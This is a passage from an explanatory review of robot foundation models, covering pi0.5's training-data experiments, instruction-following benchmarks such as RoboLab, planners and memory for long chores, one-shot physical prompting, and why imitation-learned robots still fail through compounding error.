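Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes and scored similarly in the mock rooms and the real ones. Each score was an average over ten trials. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. π0.5 could also clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, but the team only demonstrated this and did not measure how often it worked.

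Three homes are enough to show that a robot can do these chores somewhere new, but too few to estimate how often it would fail across a city's homes. This is especially true because the training data covered all four chores, so only the places and the particular objects were new.

### How many homes did it need?

The team then trained versions of the model on mobile robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. It set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of different samples, which meant that versions trained on more homes had more variety but no more data. To save computation, all versions shared a first training stage that used robot recordings but none from mobile robots.

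Average scores on the four chores in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of training locations. In a separate test, the robot had to pick out a named object from a kitchen counter and put it away. It also got better at this as the number of locations grew, and it improved faster with familiar categories of object than with new ones. More varied locations helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, as they had in the experiments with mice and water bottles.

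For comparison, the team trained another model whose data included the test rooms. It scored about the same as the model trained on 104 other locations, so by that point unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main thing holding the robot back. Black and colleagues describe some faults that would be a problem in any home: some cabinets are physically hard for the robot to open, its arm can block its view of a spill it is supposed to wipe, and the model sometimes opens and closes the same drawer several times.

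Two more models skipped the first stage of training and learned only from mobile robot data, one from the 104 locations and the other from the test rooms. Both did significantly worse. The second result is more surprising, because even data from the test rooms did not make up for the missing data from other robots. Data from a hundred homes was enough for π0.5 only because of its other training.

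### What each source contributed

The company's own announcement gives figures for the object test with different data sources removed. The robot had to choose from five objects, and the correct one was furthest away, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The new categories were a funnel, a pill bottle, two kinds of lighter and a pair of safety goggles.

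| Training data | Familiar categories: chose the right object | Familiar categories: put it in the right place | New categories: chose the right object | New categories: put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No stationary robots in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

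The full model scored higher with new object categories than with familiar ones, but the two tests were different. The familiar objects had to go into a drawer in some trials and a sink in others, while the new ones only went into a drawer, so it is safer to compare figures within a column.

Removing the web data barely changed performance on familiar object categories but lowered it by 20 percentage points on new ones. Black and colleagues suggest that web data helps the model recognise objects that no robot in its training data has handled. That is plausible, since a robot that has never encountered safety goggles may still have learned the name from a captioned photograph.

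Much of what π0.5 needed was data from other kinds of robots. Its performance fell most when those recordings were removed from training. Without the recordings from stationary robots, its choices among new objects were not far above chance. These arms had no wheels and different bodies, yet their recordings mattered more here than the web data did.

The results for whole chores were similar. Each version did 40 trials, ten for each chore. Removing either the stationary or the laboratory recordings significantly lowered the scores, and removing both lowered them further. Removing web data made no statistically significant difference to the average, although the score for putting items in drawers fell. With only 40 trials per version, a modest effect of web data could easily have gone undetected.

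Black and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing subtasks:

- **The full model** did best. It even outperformed a human expert who chose the subtasks for the robot.
- **A version that trained on subtask labels but did not write subtasks while running** was the second-best model.
- **A version with no subtask labels in training** did significantly worse.
- **Versions without verbal instructions or without web data** were also significantly worse, although verbal instructions made up only about 11% of the mobile robot examples used to teach subtask choice.
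- **GPT-4**, choosing from a list of common subtasks without any training on robot data, did worst.

Much of the benefit of subtasks therefore came from learning about them, and a smaller part from writing them down during the task. Perhaps the labels teach the network to recognize which stage a chore has reached, and it can use that information without putting it into words. The model may have beaten the human expert because it had learned which commands its own movements could carry out. GPT-4 was already two years old, so its poor result is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

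Outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the public release of π0.5 left out subtask prediction, so tests of the open version don't cover the full method.

### Same robot data, different result

Removing a source also shrinks the dataset, so a worse score may only reflect having less data. Dataset size is a weaker explanation for the gap between π0.5 and π0, the company's previous model. Both models trained on the same robot recordings for a similar number of steps, but π0.5 also had web data and subtask labels, and it scored significantly higher in the mock rooms. π0 still scored lower after the team trained it for longer, up to 300,000 steps, so more computation on the same recordings did not replace the other data.

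π0 also used a different training procedure, so the team built an improved π0 that shared π0.5's combination of tokens and flow matching. π0.5 still did significantly better on the chores. In the object test, however, it followed instructions only slightly more often than the improved π0, and both were far ahead of the original. A large part of the gain in following instructions seems to have come from representing movements as tokens, which has nothing to do with either the amount or the variety of data.

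Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute have since tested mixed training data much more thoroughly. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* compares 89 policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. The team started with 523 hours of recordings from their own robots and added other sources one at a time.

Web data, written descriptions of robot and human videos, and recordings from other robots all helped when the lighting or textures changed, when the task was new, or when the robot had to follow an unfamiliar instruction. The gains added up, and a model with all the useful sources succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on unseen tasks. None of the additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks in familiar conditions, so a company that tests its robots only on familiar work could conclude that mixed data is useless.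 This pattern fits the π0.5 results well, including the finding that web data helped with safety goggles but hardly at all with cups.

The Toyota results also support two decisions in π0.5's second stage. Recordings from other robots helped most when the team used them only in the first stage, whereas web data helped in both. But Lin, Arora and colleagues found no benefit from movement tokens, and FAST tokens made their policies worse at unseen tasks. The harm was smaller when they trained the tokens on more robot data, and they suggest that the method might help with much larger datasets. If so, the best training recipe depends partly on scale, and an ingredient that helps one company may not help a laboratory with less data.

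They ran their tests in simulation and on a two-armed robot at a table, so the results are not evidence of how a robot would perform in unfamiliar homes. Their "unseen tasks" also reused familiar objects and surroundings.

Later work at Physical Intelligence found that extra robot data can make a model worse. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues ranked recordings of people operating robots to fold laundry by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. With ordinary training, adding the poorer recordings could hurt the model because it learned a blend of good and bad technique. When each recording was labeled with its speed, quality and any mistakes, the model kept improving as the data grew. The team could then ask the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes at run time.

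In another experiment, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the greatest variety of tasks. This hurt performance on new short tasks far more than removing a random 20% did. Both versions lost the same amount of data, so the comparison isolates the effect of variety better than any of the π0.5 experiments that removed a whole source.

### Could more robot data have replaced the rest?

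Black and colleagues say brute-force data coverage is infeasible for long chores because cleaning a kitchen takes several kinds of knowledge at once. More plates and kitchens in the data will help a robot pick up plates, but other parts of the job require it to change familiar skills or use them in a new order. Others depend on knowing what things are for, such as which object on the counter is probably a drying rack. Recording robots in thousands of kitchens would be a very expensive way to teach them what a drying rack looks like, since the web already has many labelled pictures.

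This is a good argument for using other sources first, but a weaker one that robot data alone could never be enough. The team doesn't estimate how many homes or hours of robot data that would take, and its own results suggest that a robot doesn't need to see every combination of kitchen, dish and chore. About a hundred locations were enough to match a model trained in the test rooms, but only when other data was added. Nobody tested whether a thousand locations would be enough without it.

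In one case from the Toyota study, robot data did replace another source. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained a network to infer codes for the movement between video frames, as a stand-in for missing motor commands. Pretraining on these codes helped when they had little data from the target robot, but the benefit shrank as they added more. Some of π0.5's ingredients could also become less useful as mobile robot data grows. A company could test this by removing the web data or the subtask labels, spending the savings on recording mobile robots in more homes, and comparing the new version with the original on the same chores. The π0.5 experiments removed sources without replacing them, so they show that the mixture was better for a fixed amount of mobile robot data, but not how much of that data it would take for the mixture to stop mattering.

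## How does a robot know what is being asked and how far it has got?

The chores in the π0.5 tests were easy to specify. "Place the dishes in the sink" names the objects and the destination, the plates can go in any order, and the cameras show which dishes are still on the counter. A request to put away the groceries is much harder because the robot has to work out what the finished kitchen should look like, which steps must come first and, halfway through, what it has already done.

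### What a request leaves out

Some of the missing information is about preferences. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, how to arrange the labels, or that the owner likes the jars pushed up against one side of the fridge. The request also leaves out limits, such as how much weight a glass shelf can take, and outcomes to avoid, such as tins on top of the eggs. People rarely mention these because another adult would already know them.

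Order matters too. The robot has to open the fridge before it can put anything inside, and the frozen peas are more urgent than the pasta.

More recordings of short tasks don't automatically teach a robot to work out what is being asked or how far it has got. A typical demonstration might begin with the fridge open and the milk on the counter, and end a few seconds later with the milk on a shelf. Ten thousand more like it should improve the robot's grasping. But if the person decided before the recording began to deal with the peas first, the recording doesn't include that decision for the policy to imitate.

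Memory is a different problem, because a standard policy has nowhere to keep it. The network that imitation learning trains, $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$, depends only on the current observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. So for any two moments $t$ and $t'$ in the same job,

$$o_t = o_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_{t'},\ell)$$

Suppose a robot has to check whether there is butter in the fridge. With the door shut, its cameras may record the same images before and after it looks inside. The policy then assigns the same probability to opening the door both times, so the robot may keep checking. This could be why π0.5 sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. More demonstrations can't fix the problem, because the network's input still wouldn't show whether the robot had already looked.

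*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real robot arm at Apple could remember hidden objects and follow instructions that contain an exception. In the memory task, the robot had to cover each cube with a cup and then uncover the yellow cube. π0.5 and a world-action model called FLUX 3 Action each failed all nine trials, but their movements were inconsistent, so they may not have understood the task well enough for memory to matter. In the exception task, the robot had to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin. π0.5 succeeded in three of nine trials and FLUX 3 Action in two, and both sometimes picked up the hammer. The team's own system, AMP1, in which a general-purpose AI model directs the arm, succeeded in every trial of both tasks.

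### Vaguer instructions and longer tasks

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording and difficulty matter, using 120 tasks in which a simulated arm moves objects around a table. The policies it tested had learned from DROID, a collection of real recordings from the same type of arm, so they could not have memorised the simulator. Each policy attempted each task ten times, and software checked where the objects ended up.

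Every task has a default, a vague and a specific wording. For one task, Yang and colleagues give "Pack canned foods into the bin" as the default, "Pack cans" as the vague version, and "Pick up the canned food item and place it inside the bin" as the specific one. *ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for most of the models below, and Bagherieh and colleagues measured AMP1.

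| Model | Type | Vague | Default | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 5.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 9.2% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World-action model | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| AMP1 | General-purpose AI model | 84.0% | 85.6% | 87.1% |

Vague instructions cut π0.5's success rate almost in half. Extra detail didn't change its success rate, and NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* reports that too much detail sometimes makes performance worse.

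Results for single tasks are rough because they rest on few trials, but they suggest what went wrong. π0.5 succeeded 80% of the time when told "Put the white mugs in the grey bin", but never when told "Put away mugs". When told "Empty the grey bin", it tried to grab the bin instead of taking out the bananas. Yang and colleagues suspect that VLAs match keywords rather than infer the goal.

A test on a real robot gave similar results. In *RoboFollow* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training data and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new set contained a different mix of tasks, but even when only trials of picking up objects are compared, success fell from 14 of 20 to 6 of 30. In one trial, π0.5 reached for a blue cube when told to pick up a red one.

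Some of RoboLab's vague instructions would also puzzle a person. For example, "Sort some of the tools" is supposed to mean putting the red and black hammers in the left bin. But AMP1 lost less than two percentage points when the wording became vague, so a capable system can evidently work out most of these requests from the scene. The larger drops for the other models are mostly due to weaknesses in those models.

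To rate how hard a task is, Yang and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{difficulty} = N_{\text{subtasks}} + \max(w_{\text{skill}})$$

Here $N_{\text{subtasks}}$ is the number of steps, and $w_{\text{skill}}$ runs from 0 for recognising an object to 3 for turning one over. A total of up to 2 counts as simple, 3 or 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex. The next table uses the default wording. Its first five rows are the models in the original paper, and the last three are the top entries on NVIDIA's public leaderboard as of 5 December 2026. Lakeside is a learned policy with 5 billion parameters, while SenseNova-RoboRSI, like AMP1, relies on a general-purpose AI model.

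| Model | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, trained to output movements | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| π0-FAST | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Lakeside | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
| AMP1 | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |

All eight did worst on complex tasks. Part of the drop is because longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail, and the difficulty score also mixes length with dexterity. Yet π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time on tasks with seven subtasks, but never on tasks that were slightly shorter or longer. Most of those successes came from a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin. The blocks could go in any order, and the robot could see what remained from the ones left on the table. Length seems to be less of a problem when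 a robot doesn't have to plan or remember what it has done.

Even AMP1's scores don't show that a robot could put away a week's shopping, because the average RoboLab task has only about two subtasks. The success check can also miss things the robot should not have done. NVIDIA describes a run that the software counted as a success even though the policy, after putting all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed, added an orange.

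### A planner that issues one step at a time

The oldest remedy is to let a separate program choose the steps. SayCan, the Google system from 2022, had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a can or going to the table. At each point it chose the skill $k$ with the highest value of

$$p(k \text{ is useful} \mid \ell, \text{steps so far}) \times p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid o_t)$$

A language model estimated the first probability from the request and the list of steps already taken. A network trained on robot experience estimated the second from the current scene. If the fridge is shut, "put the milk in the fridge" is useful but unlikely to work, so "open the fridge" scores higher. The robot carries out that skill, adds it to the list and chooses again. The list gives the system an order of steps and a simple memory, but the original SayCan did not check whether a skill had worked. If the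 robot dropped the milk on the way, the list would still show it as put away.

Google DeepMind kept this division of labour in Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025. Its planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, analyses the camera images and can search the web, for example for local recycling rules. It sends the next step in ordinary language to a VLA, which moves the arms. The planner then checks progress using new images. π0.5 handles both planning and control in one network.

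A planner's text helps only if the policy uses it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that π0.5 often doesn't. When they trained it with written plans or subtask names, the part that produces movements made little use of the text, probably because it could predict the movement from the image alone, which is another case of shortcut learning.

Their remedy, ARC, started with about 75,000 existing DROID recordings. An AI model wrote notes on them explaining the robot's next movement: what is true now, what the movement should change, what to avoid, and how much of the task is complete. The team then trained π0.5 to predict the movements from the notes as well as the images. In about 5% of cases, they replaced the note with one that contradicted the recorded movement, and penalised π0.5 if it still predicted the recorded movement. This made it harder for π0.5 to ignore the notes.

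While the robot runs, a separate vision-language model with 35 billion parameters writes new notes from the instruction and the current images. In one real-robot run it did so about once a second, while the policy controlled the arm 15 times a second. π0.5's success rate on RoboLab rose to about 45% with all three wordings, so vague instructions no longer made a difference. On 28 real-robot tasks that the team designed to require reasoning, its success rate rose by 82.2 percentage points. The team collected no new robot recordings for this, but the model that writes the notes is large and was trained on a great deal of general data.

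Understanding a request better doesn't help if the robot lacks the skill to carry it out. *Atomic-WAM* (2026) describes another system that adds a reasoning model, in this case to Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. Vague wording lowered the system's score by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy alone. But on tasks such as stacking and reorienting objects, the system scored slightly lower than Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, 25.9% to 27.3%.

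A robot putting away shopping can't tell from the items alone where the owner likes the jars kept. It could look in the fridge for clues, or ask. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* includes gathering missing information, asking for help and checking the physical result of each step among the abilities a robot needs for long jobs.

### Keeping track of progress

The simplest way to give a policy memory is to feed it recent images as well as the current one. That would stop a robot from checking the fridge twice in ten seconds. But processing long videos takes a lot of computation, so the memory is usually short.

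Written notes can cover a whole job with much less computation. In ARC, part of each note records progress, for example, that the milk has been put away but the jars are still on the counter. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that this helped robots keep the remaining steps in order and correct failed attempts. But the notes can be wrong. If the model writes that the eggs are in the fridge when they are still in the bag, the robot may leave them there.

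A robot could also remember things from one job to the next, including preferences people forget to mention. Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a folder where it could save notes and code between attempts, and tested it on 42 simulated two-armed tasks. In one, the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The scoring required the tile to be the right way up, but this was not in the instruction. After one success and one failure, the system compared the final images, found that the tile's symbol was upside down in the failed attempt, and saved a rule about which end was the top. After another round of practice and a second rule about when to open the gripper, its success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

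Across all 42 tasks, practice raised the average success rate from 26.4% to 84.1% without changing the model's parameters. The team allowed up to 48 practice attempts per task and evaluated the best of five practice runs, which inflates the final figure. In a stricter test, the system got one attempt at each task in turn, and its average still rose to 57.6%. In both tests, the simulator reported whether each attempt had succeeded. In a home, a person would have to give the robot that feedback, for example by telling it that the jars were on the wrong side.

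### Showing the robot instead of telling it

Paxton argues that people should be able to instruct robots with a video, because a demonstration contains details that are hard to put into words. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports an attempt at this, which the company calls physical prompting.

A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which record images and movements for 3 to 12 seconds. Software then places the recording in the model's context window, the stretch of input that the model can use at one time. The window holds 30 seconds of input, and the robot's own recent observations fill the rest. The model produces the next movements from everything in the window, much as a language model continues a text. If the window contains a recording of someone unscrewing a lid and then a view of another closed jar,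 the model is likely to produce unscrewing movements, without any change to its parameters.

On ten tasks, including opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of wallets, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average after a single demonstration. When Generalist AI instead made ten small updates to the model's parameters, using about 50 demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. The company describes the tasks as simple and short, and says skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned through further training.

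A prompt can also set the order of steps. Staff put two recordings in the prompt, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and added linking movements that appeared in neither recording. But a person had done the planning by choosing and ordering the recordings.

A demonstration conveys some preferences well, such as which way a label should face, but it can also be ambiguous. If someone moves one jar to the left side of the fridge, they might want the robot to move that jar, every jar, or anything blocking the milk. A demonstration is also a poor way to forbid something, because a recording in which nobody puts tins on the eggs looks like any other recording of someone unpacking a bag.

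GEN-1.5 sometimes does things nobody demonstrated. After brief training on putting a single block in a bowl, it sometimes sorted several blocks by colour, and it moved a piece of paper covering the bowl. Generalist AI reasonably presents this as a sign of physical common sense. In a kitchen, though, uncovering a bowl could be a mistake, because the owner may have covered it for a reason.

### Could larger models learn this structure?

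Defenders of scale can reply that engineers won't need to add planners and notes by hand, because a large enough model will learn to do the same work. GEN-1.5 provides some of the best evidence for this from a robot model. Generalist AI says it did not train the model to follow physical prompts, change its design to encourage this, or add the test tasks to the training data on purpose. The ability appeared after more than eight months of pretraining on recordings of people working in homes, warehouses and factories.

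The company isn't sure why. One of its suggestions is that physical work is repetitive, so a model that learns from long, continuous recordings gets practice at spotting a pattern and continuing it. A person packing boxes, for example, does the same thing hundreds of times in a row. If the suggestion is right, the form of the data matters as well as the amount, and the same number of hours cut into short, separate demonstrations might not have worked.

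It is also unclear how new the tasks were. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, is cautiously optimistic but thinks the result depends on how far the test tasks are from the pretraining data. That data covers a huge amount of household and factory work, so it probably includes many examples of zips and jar lids. Generalist AI compares prompting to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Prompting of this kind would still be useful, but less impressive than learning an unfamiliar job from one example.

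As with GEN-1, the results don't isolate the effect of scale, because the company also changed the model's design and training methods. It did not publish one-demonstration success rates for smaller models or datasets either. Paxton reports that another company, Skild, found that success with this kind of prompting follows a scaling law. But he writes that developers often have to train robot models specifically to use video prompts, which suggests that scale alone doesn't reliably produce the ability.

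Scale looks most promising for working out what a request means. AMP1 handled vague instructions well without any robot demonstrations, so this ability must have come from the general training of its underlying AI model.

Memory depends much more on design. A 12-second prompt leaves only 18 seconds of GEN-1.5's memory window for its own observations. More training could help the model use those 18 seconds better, but a minute after checking for butter, it would still have no record of having done so unless its developers lengthened the window or added a way to store notes.

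## Why does a robot that works in new places still fail so often?

Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 chores in thirty homes they had never entered, and roboticists disagree about how to interpret the 183 they didn't complete. According to 极客公园, Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability. His company is building a rival home robot, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is reasonable. A robot that sometimes makes the bed has shown that it can work in a new bedroom, but its owner still can't leave it alone with glassware, a toddler or a cat.

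Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the number proves imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time. Figure expects more data to fix the problem. Its Index announcement has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem", and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the company plans to expand its data collection a hundredfold.

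Ensslen's definition combines two faults that may need different fixes. If a robot folds towels perfectly in the laboratory but badly in a stranger's bedroom, it has failed to generalise. If it drops every ninth towel in both places, it is unreliable, and training in more bedrooms may not help much. Testing the same policy in familiar and unfamiliar homes would distinguish the two faults, but Figure's thirty homes were all unfamiliar.

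In the closest comparison, Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did no better on a chore both models did, even though it was tested where it had trained. π0.5 also scored about the same whether or not its training data included the test rooms. These results suggest that many of the 183 failures would have happened in a familiar home too.

### Fourteen toys in a row

Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot dealt with every item. Suppose the robot succeeds with each item with probability $p$, and that one item has no effect on the next. The probability $P$ of finishing a chore with $n$ items is then

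$$P = p^{\,n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = P^{1/n}$$

The table applies this to Figure's results. It treats making the bed as four items, two pillows and two duvet corners.

| Chore | Items | Success on whole chore | Implied success per item | Per item, for 99% on whole chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 4 | 62% | 88.8% | 99.75% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 67% | 90.5% | 99.75% |
| Tidying toys | About 14 | 40% | 93.7% | 99.93% |

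Tidying toys had the lowest score of the three chores but the highest implied success rate per item. To finish the chore 99% of the time, the robot could fail with only about one toy in 1,400, compared with one in 16 now.

How much data that would take depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows, which Figure hasn't published. If four times as much data halved the failures per toy, a hundred times as much would cut them tenfold and raise the score for the whole chore from 40% to about 91%. Reaching 99% would take nearly 8,000 times as much. So Figure's next datasets could bring the large gains it expects and still fall short on the last few percentage points, which worry Zhao. In an interview with Scientific American, one roboticist called reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck and said that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

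Real failures are not independent. Suppose the robot handles 99% of toys in half of the homes but only 80% in the other half, perhaps because those have thick carpets. It would finish 14 toys in 87% of trials in the first group and 4% in the second, or 46% overall. The formula would convert that 46% into a success rate of about 95% per toy, although the true average is 89.5%. Engineers also couldn't tell from that figure that they should work on carpets. One failure can also cause others within a trial, since a robot that gets stuck behind a chair will miss every toy it hasn't yet picked up.

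Recovery changes the sum much more. If each attempt to pick up a toy works with probability $q$, and the robot can make up to $r$ attempts, its chance of success with that toy is

$$p = 1-(1-q)^r$$

A robot that grasps correctly only 80% of the time but can try five times per toy would succeed with 99.97% of toys and finish all 14 in 99.6% of trials. This assumes that it notices each miss, has time to try again, and doesn't repeat the same mistake. It also assumes that a miss does no lasting harm, which isn't true if the gripper knocks the toy under the sofa.

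Helix 2.5 can recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot misses the last item on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. The robot can also step back when it is badly placed for a task. The 56% figure already includes every recovery that worked within the time limit, though 爱范儿 offers the robot's ability to recover as a reason not to be discouraged by that figure.

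### How one small mistake leads to others

Robots trained by imitation learning fail partly because of compounding error, in which each small mistake makes the next one more likely. A robot that grips a towel two centimetres from the corner leaves it hanging crookedly, and a few steps later the robot may face a crumpled heap that no demonstrator had to deal with.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic analysis in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a situation like those in the demonstrations, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so a mistake at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

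$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

In the worst case, the average number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. With one mistake per thousand steps, that average is about 5 in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. Many policies do better than the worst case.

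The analysis suits choices such as chess moves, where an action is either right or wrong. Robots output continuous numbers, so a strict count would mark nearly every action wrong, even if the policy moves the arm 4.12 centimetres where the demonstrator moved it 4.13. Researchers instead have to measure how far the robot strays, and that distance can grow much faster.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some tasks it grows exponentially. In simplified form,

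$$E_{\text{run}} \;\gtrsim\; C^{\,T} E_{\text{demo}}, \qquad C>1$$

Here $E_{\text{demo}}$ is the policy's error on the expert's recordings, and $E_{\text{run}}$ is how far the robot strays from the expert's behaviour when it runs the policy. If $C$ were 1.1, the error would grow about 117-fold over 50 steps and nearly 14,000-fold over 100.

Surprisingly, this can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances fade by themselves, as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has its own expert, whose reactions to a disturbance would make it worse in the other system. A learner that imitates the recordings closely has to react in some way, and in at least one of the systems its reactions turn small errors into large ones.

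In a simulation of such a system, policies that imitated the expert ended up further off course than one that did nothing. The policy that did nothing made larger errors at first, but its errors didn't accumulate.

The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from expert recordings and produces a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state with at most a fixed amount of randomness. It doesn't mean that every household task is this hard. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation can work if the recordings are varied enough around the expert's usual path. But if the system is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, there are tasks for which no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error by watching the expert alone, even if its policy isn't simple.

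### When action chunks and corrections help

The simple case does not apply to most current robot policies, because they predict movements in chunks. Chunks make a robot slower to react, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that they can also prevent error from growing exponentially. Each time a policy takes in new images, it may react wrongly to its own last mistake. If it carries out a long enough chunk first, a stable system has time to settle before the policy reacts again.

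This works only if the system is stable without the policy's help. Many robot arms meet that condition when the policy outputs target positions, because a fast motor controller keeps pulling the arm towards each target. But the objects the arm handles may not be stable. If the arm tips over a cup, the cup won't stand up again during the rest of the chunk.

For less stable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend having software add small random errors to the expert's movements during demonstrations and recording how the expert responds. This gives the policy examples of getting back on course after small errors. The team proved that this prevents error from growing exponentially if the expert can recover from such disturbances. In simulations of a running robot, the method worked about as well as more elaborate ones in which an expert repeatedly corrects the learner.

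Both remedies deal with small deviations. Random noise added while a person folds towels on a table would not produce anything close to a towel on the floor, so somebody has to record how to recover from a dropped towel, or the robot has to learn by dropping towels itself. More recordings of flawless folding would do little to help with either small or large deviations.

### Why better predictions may not mean fewer failures

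Figure and Generalist used action prediction error for their scaling laws, but errors compound from step to step, which weakens the link between a model's prediction error and its success rate. If errors grew by 10% at every step, reducing prediction error tenfold would let the robot go only about 24 steps further before it strayed just as far.

Averaging also weakens the link between prediction error and task success. A robot that receives 50 commands a second gets 6,000 of them in two minutes. If the crucial grasp takes half a second, it involves only 25 commands, or about 0.4% of the average. A model could therefore lower its average error without improving the grasp, and a tiny improvement in the grasp could prevent most of the failures while barely changing the average.

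Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. The company pretrained ACT-2, a laundry-folding model, on recordings of people. It also trained versions on smaller subsets of this data, some chosen for quality and others sampled uniformly from the whole collection.

| Share of pretraining data | How Sunday chose it | Prediction error on held-out data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
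| 12.5% | Uniformly | 0.0738 | 43.8% |
| 25% | Uniformly | 0.0713 | 53.6% |
| 50% | Uniformly | 0.0682 | 64.1% |
| 12.5% | For quality | 0.0700 | 75.6% |
| 25% | For quality | 0.0682 | 87.9% |
| 50% | For quality | 0.0668 | 92.3% |
| 100% | All of it | 0.0653 | 99.1% |

Two of these models had the same prediction error, 0.0682, but one succeeded 87.9% of the time and the other 64.1%. The more successful one had trained on half as much data. The best model's prediction error was only about 2% lower than the second-best model's, but its failure rate was 0.9% compared with 7.7%.

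Within each method of choosing data, success rose steadily as prediction error fell. Sunday uses the error to screen datasets before running robot trials, which is sensible, although each trend rests on only a few points. The trends also suggest that Figure could turn its accurate forecast of prediction error into a forecast of finished chores if it measured the relationship between the two. But it would have to measure that relationship again whenever the mixture of data changed. Sunday concludes that "scale alone is not enough", because the quality and composition of the data affect how much a model gains from it.

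### Learning from the robot's own attempts

If the missing data consists of the robot's own mistakes and how to get out of them, the direct way to collect it is to let the robot work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, did this at Physical Intelligence with a method called RECAP. Their model starts with the usual training on demonstrations, tens of thousands of hours of them, and then goes through one or more rounds of practice:

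1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. During training, failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
3. Software uses these estimates to label each movement according to whether it brought success closer.
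4. The policy trains on good and bad movements alike, with the labels as an extra input in words. When the robot next works, the software always gives it the label for good movements.

The labels in the third step come from a quantity called the advantage. In simplified notation,

$$A_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is minus the number of remaining steps that the second network predicts from the observation at moment $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps since then. If the network predicts 100 more steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 60, the advantage is $-20-60+100=20$, so those movements saved time. If the robot instead dropped the shirt and the prediction rose to 150, the advantage would be $-20-150+100=-70$. Movements whose advantage is above a threshold get the positive label, and so do all the expert's corrections.

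RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning that also uses failed attempts, which ordinary imitation would have to throw away or copy.

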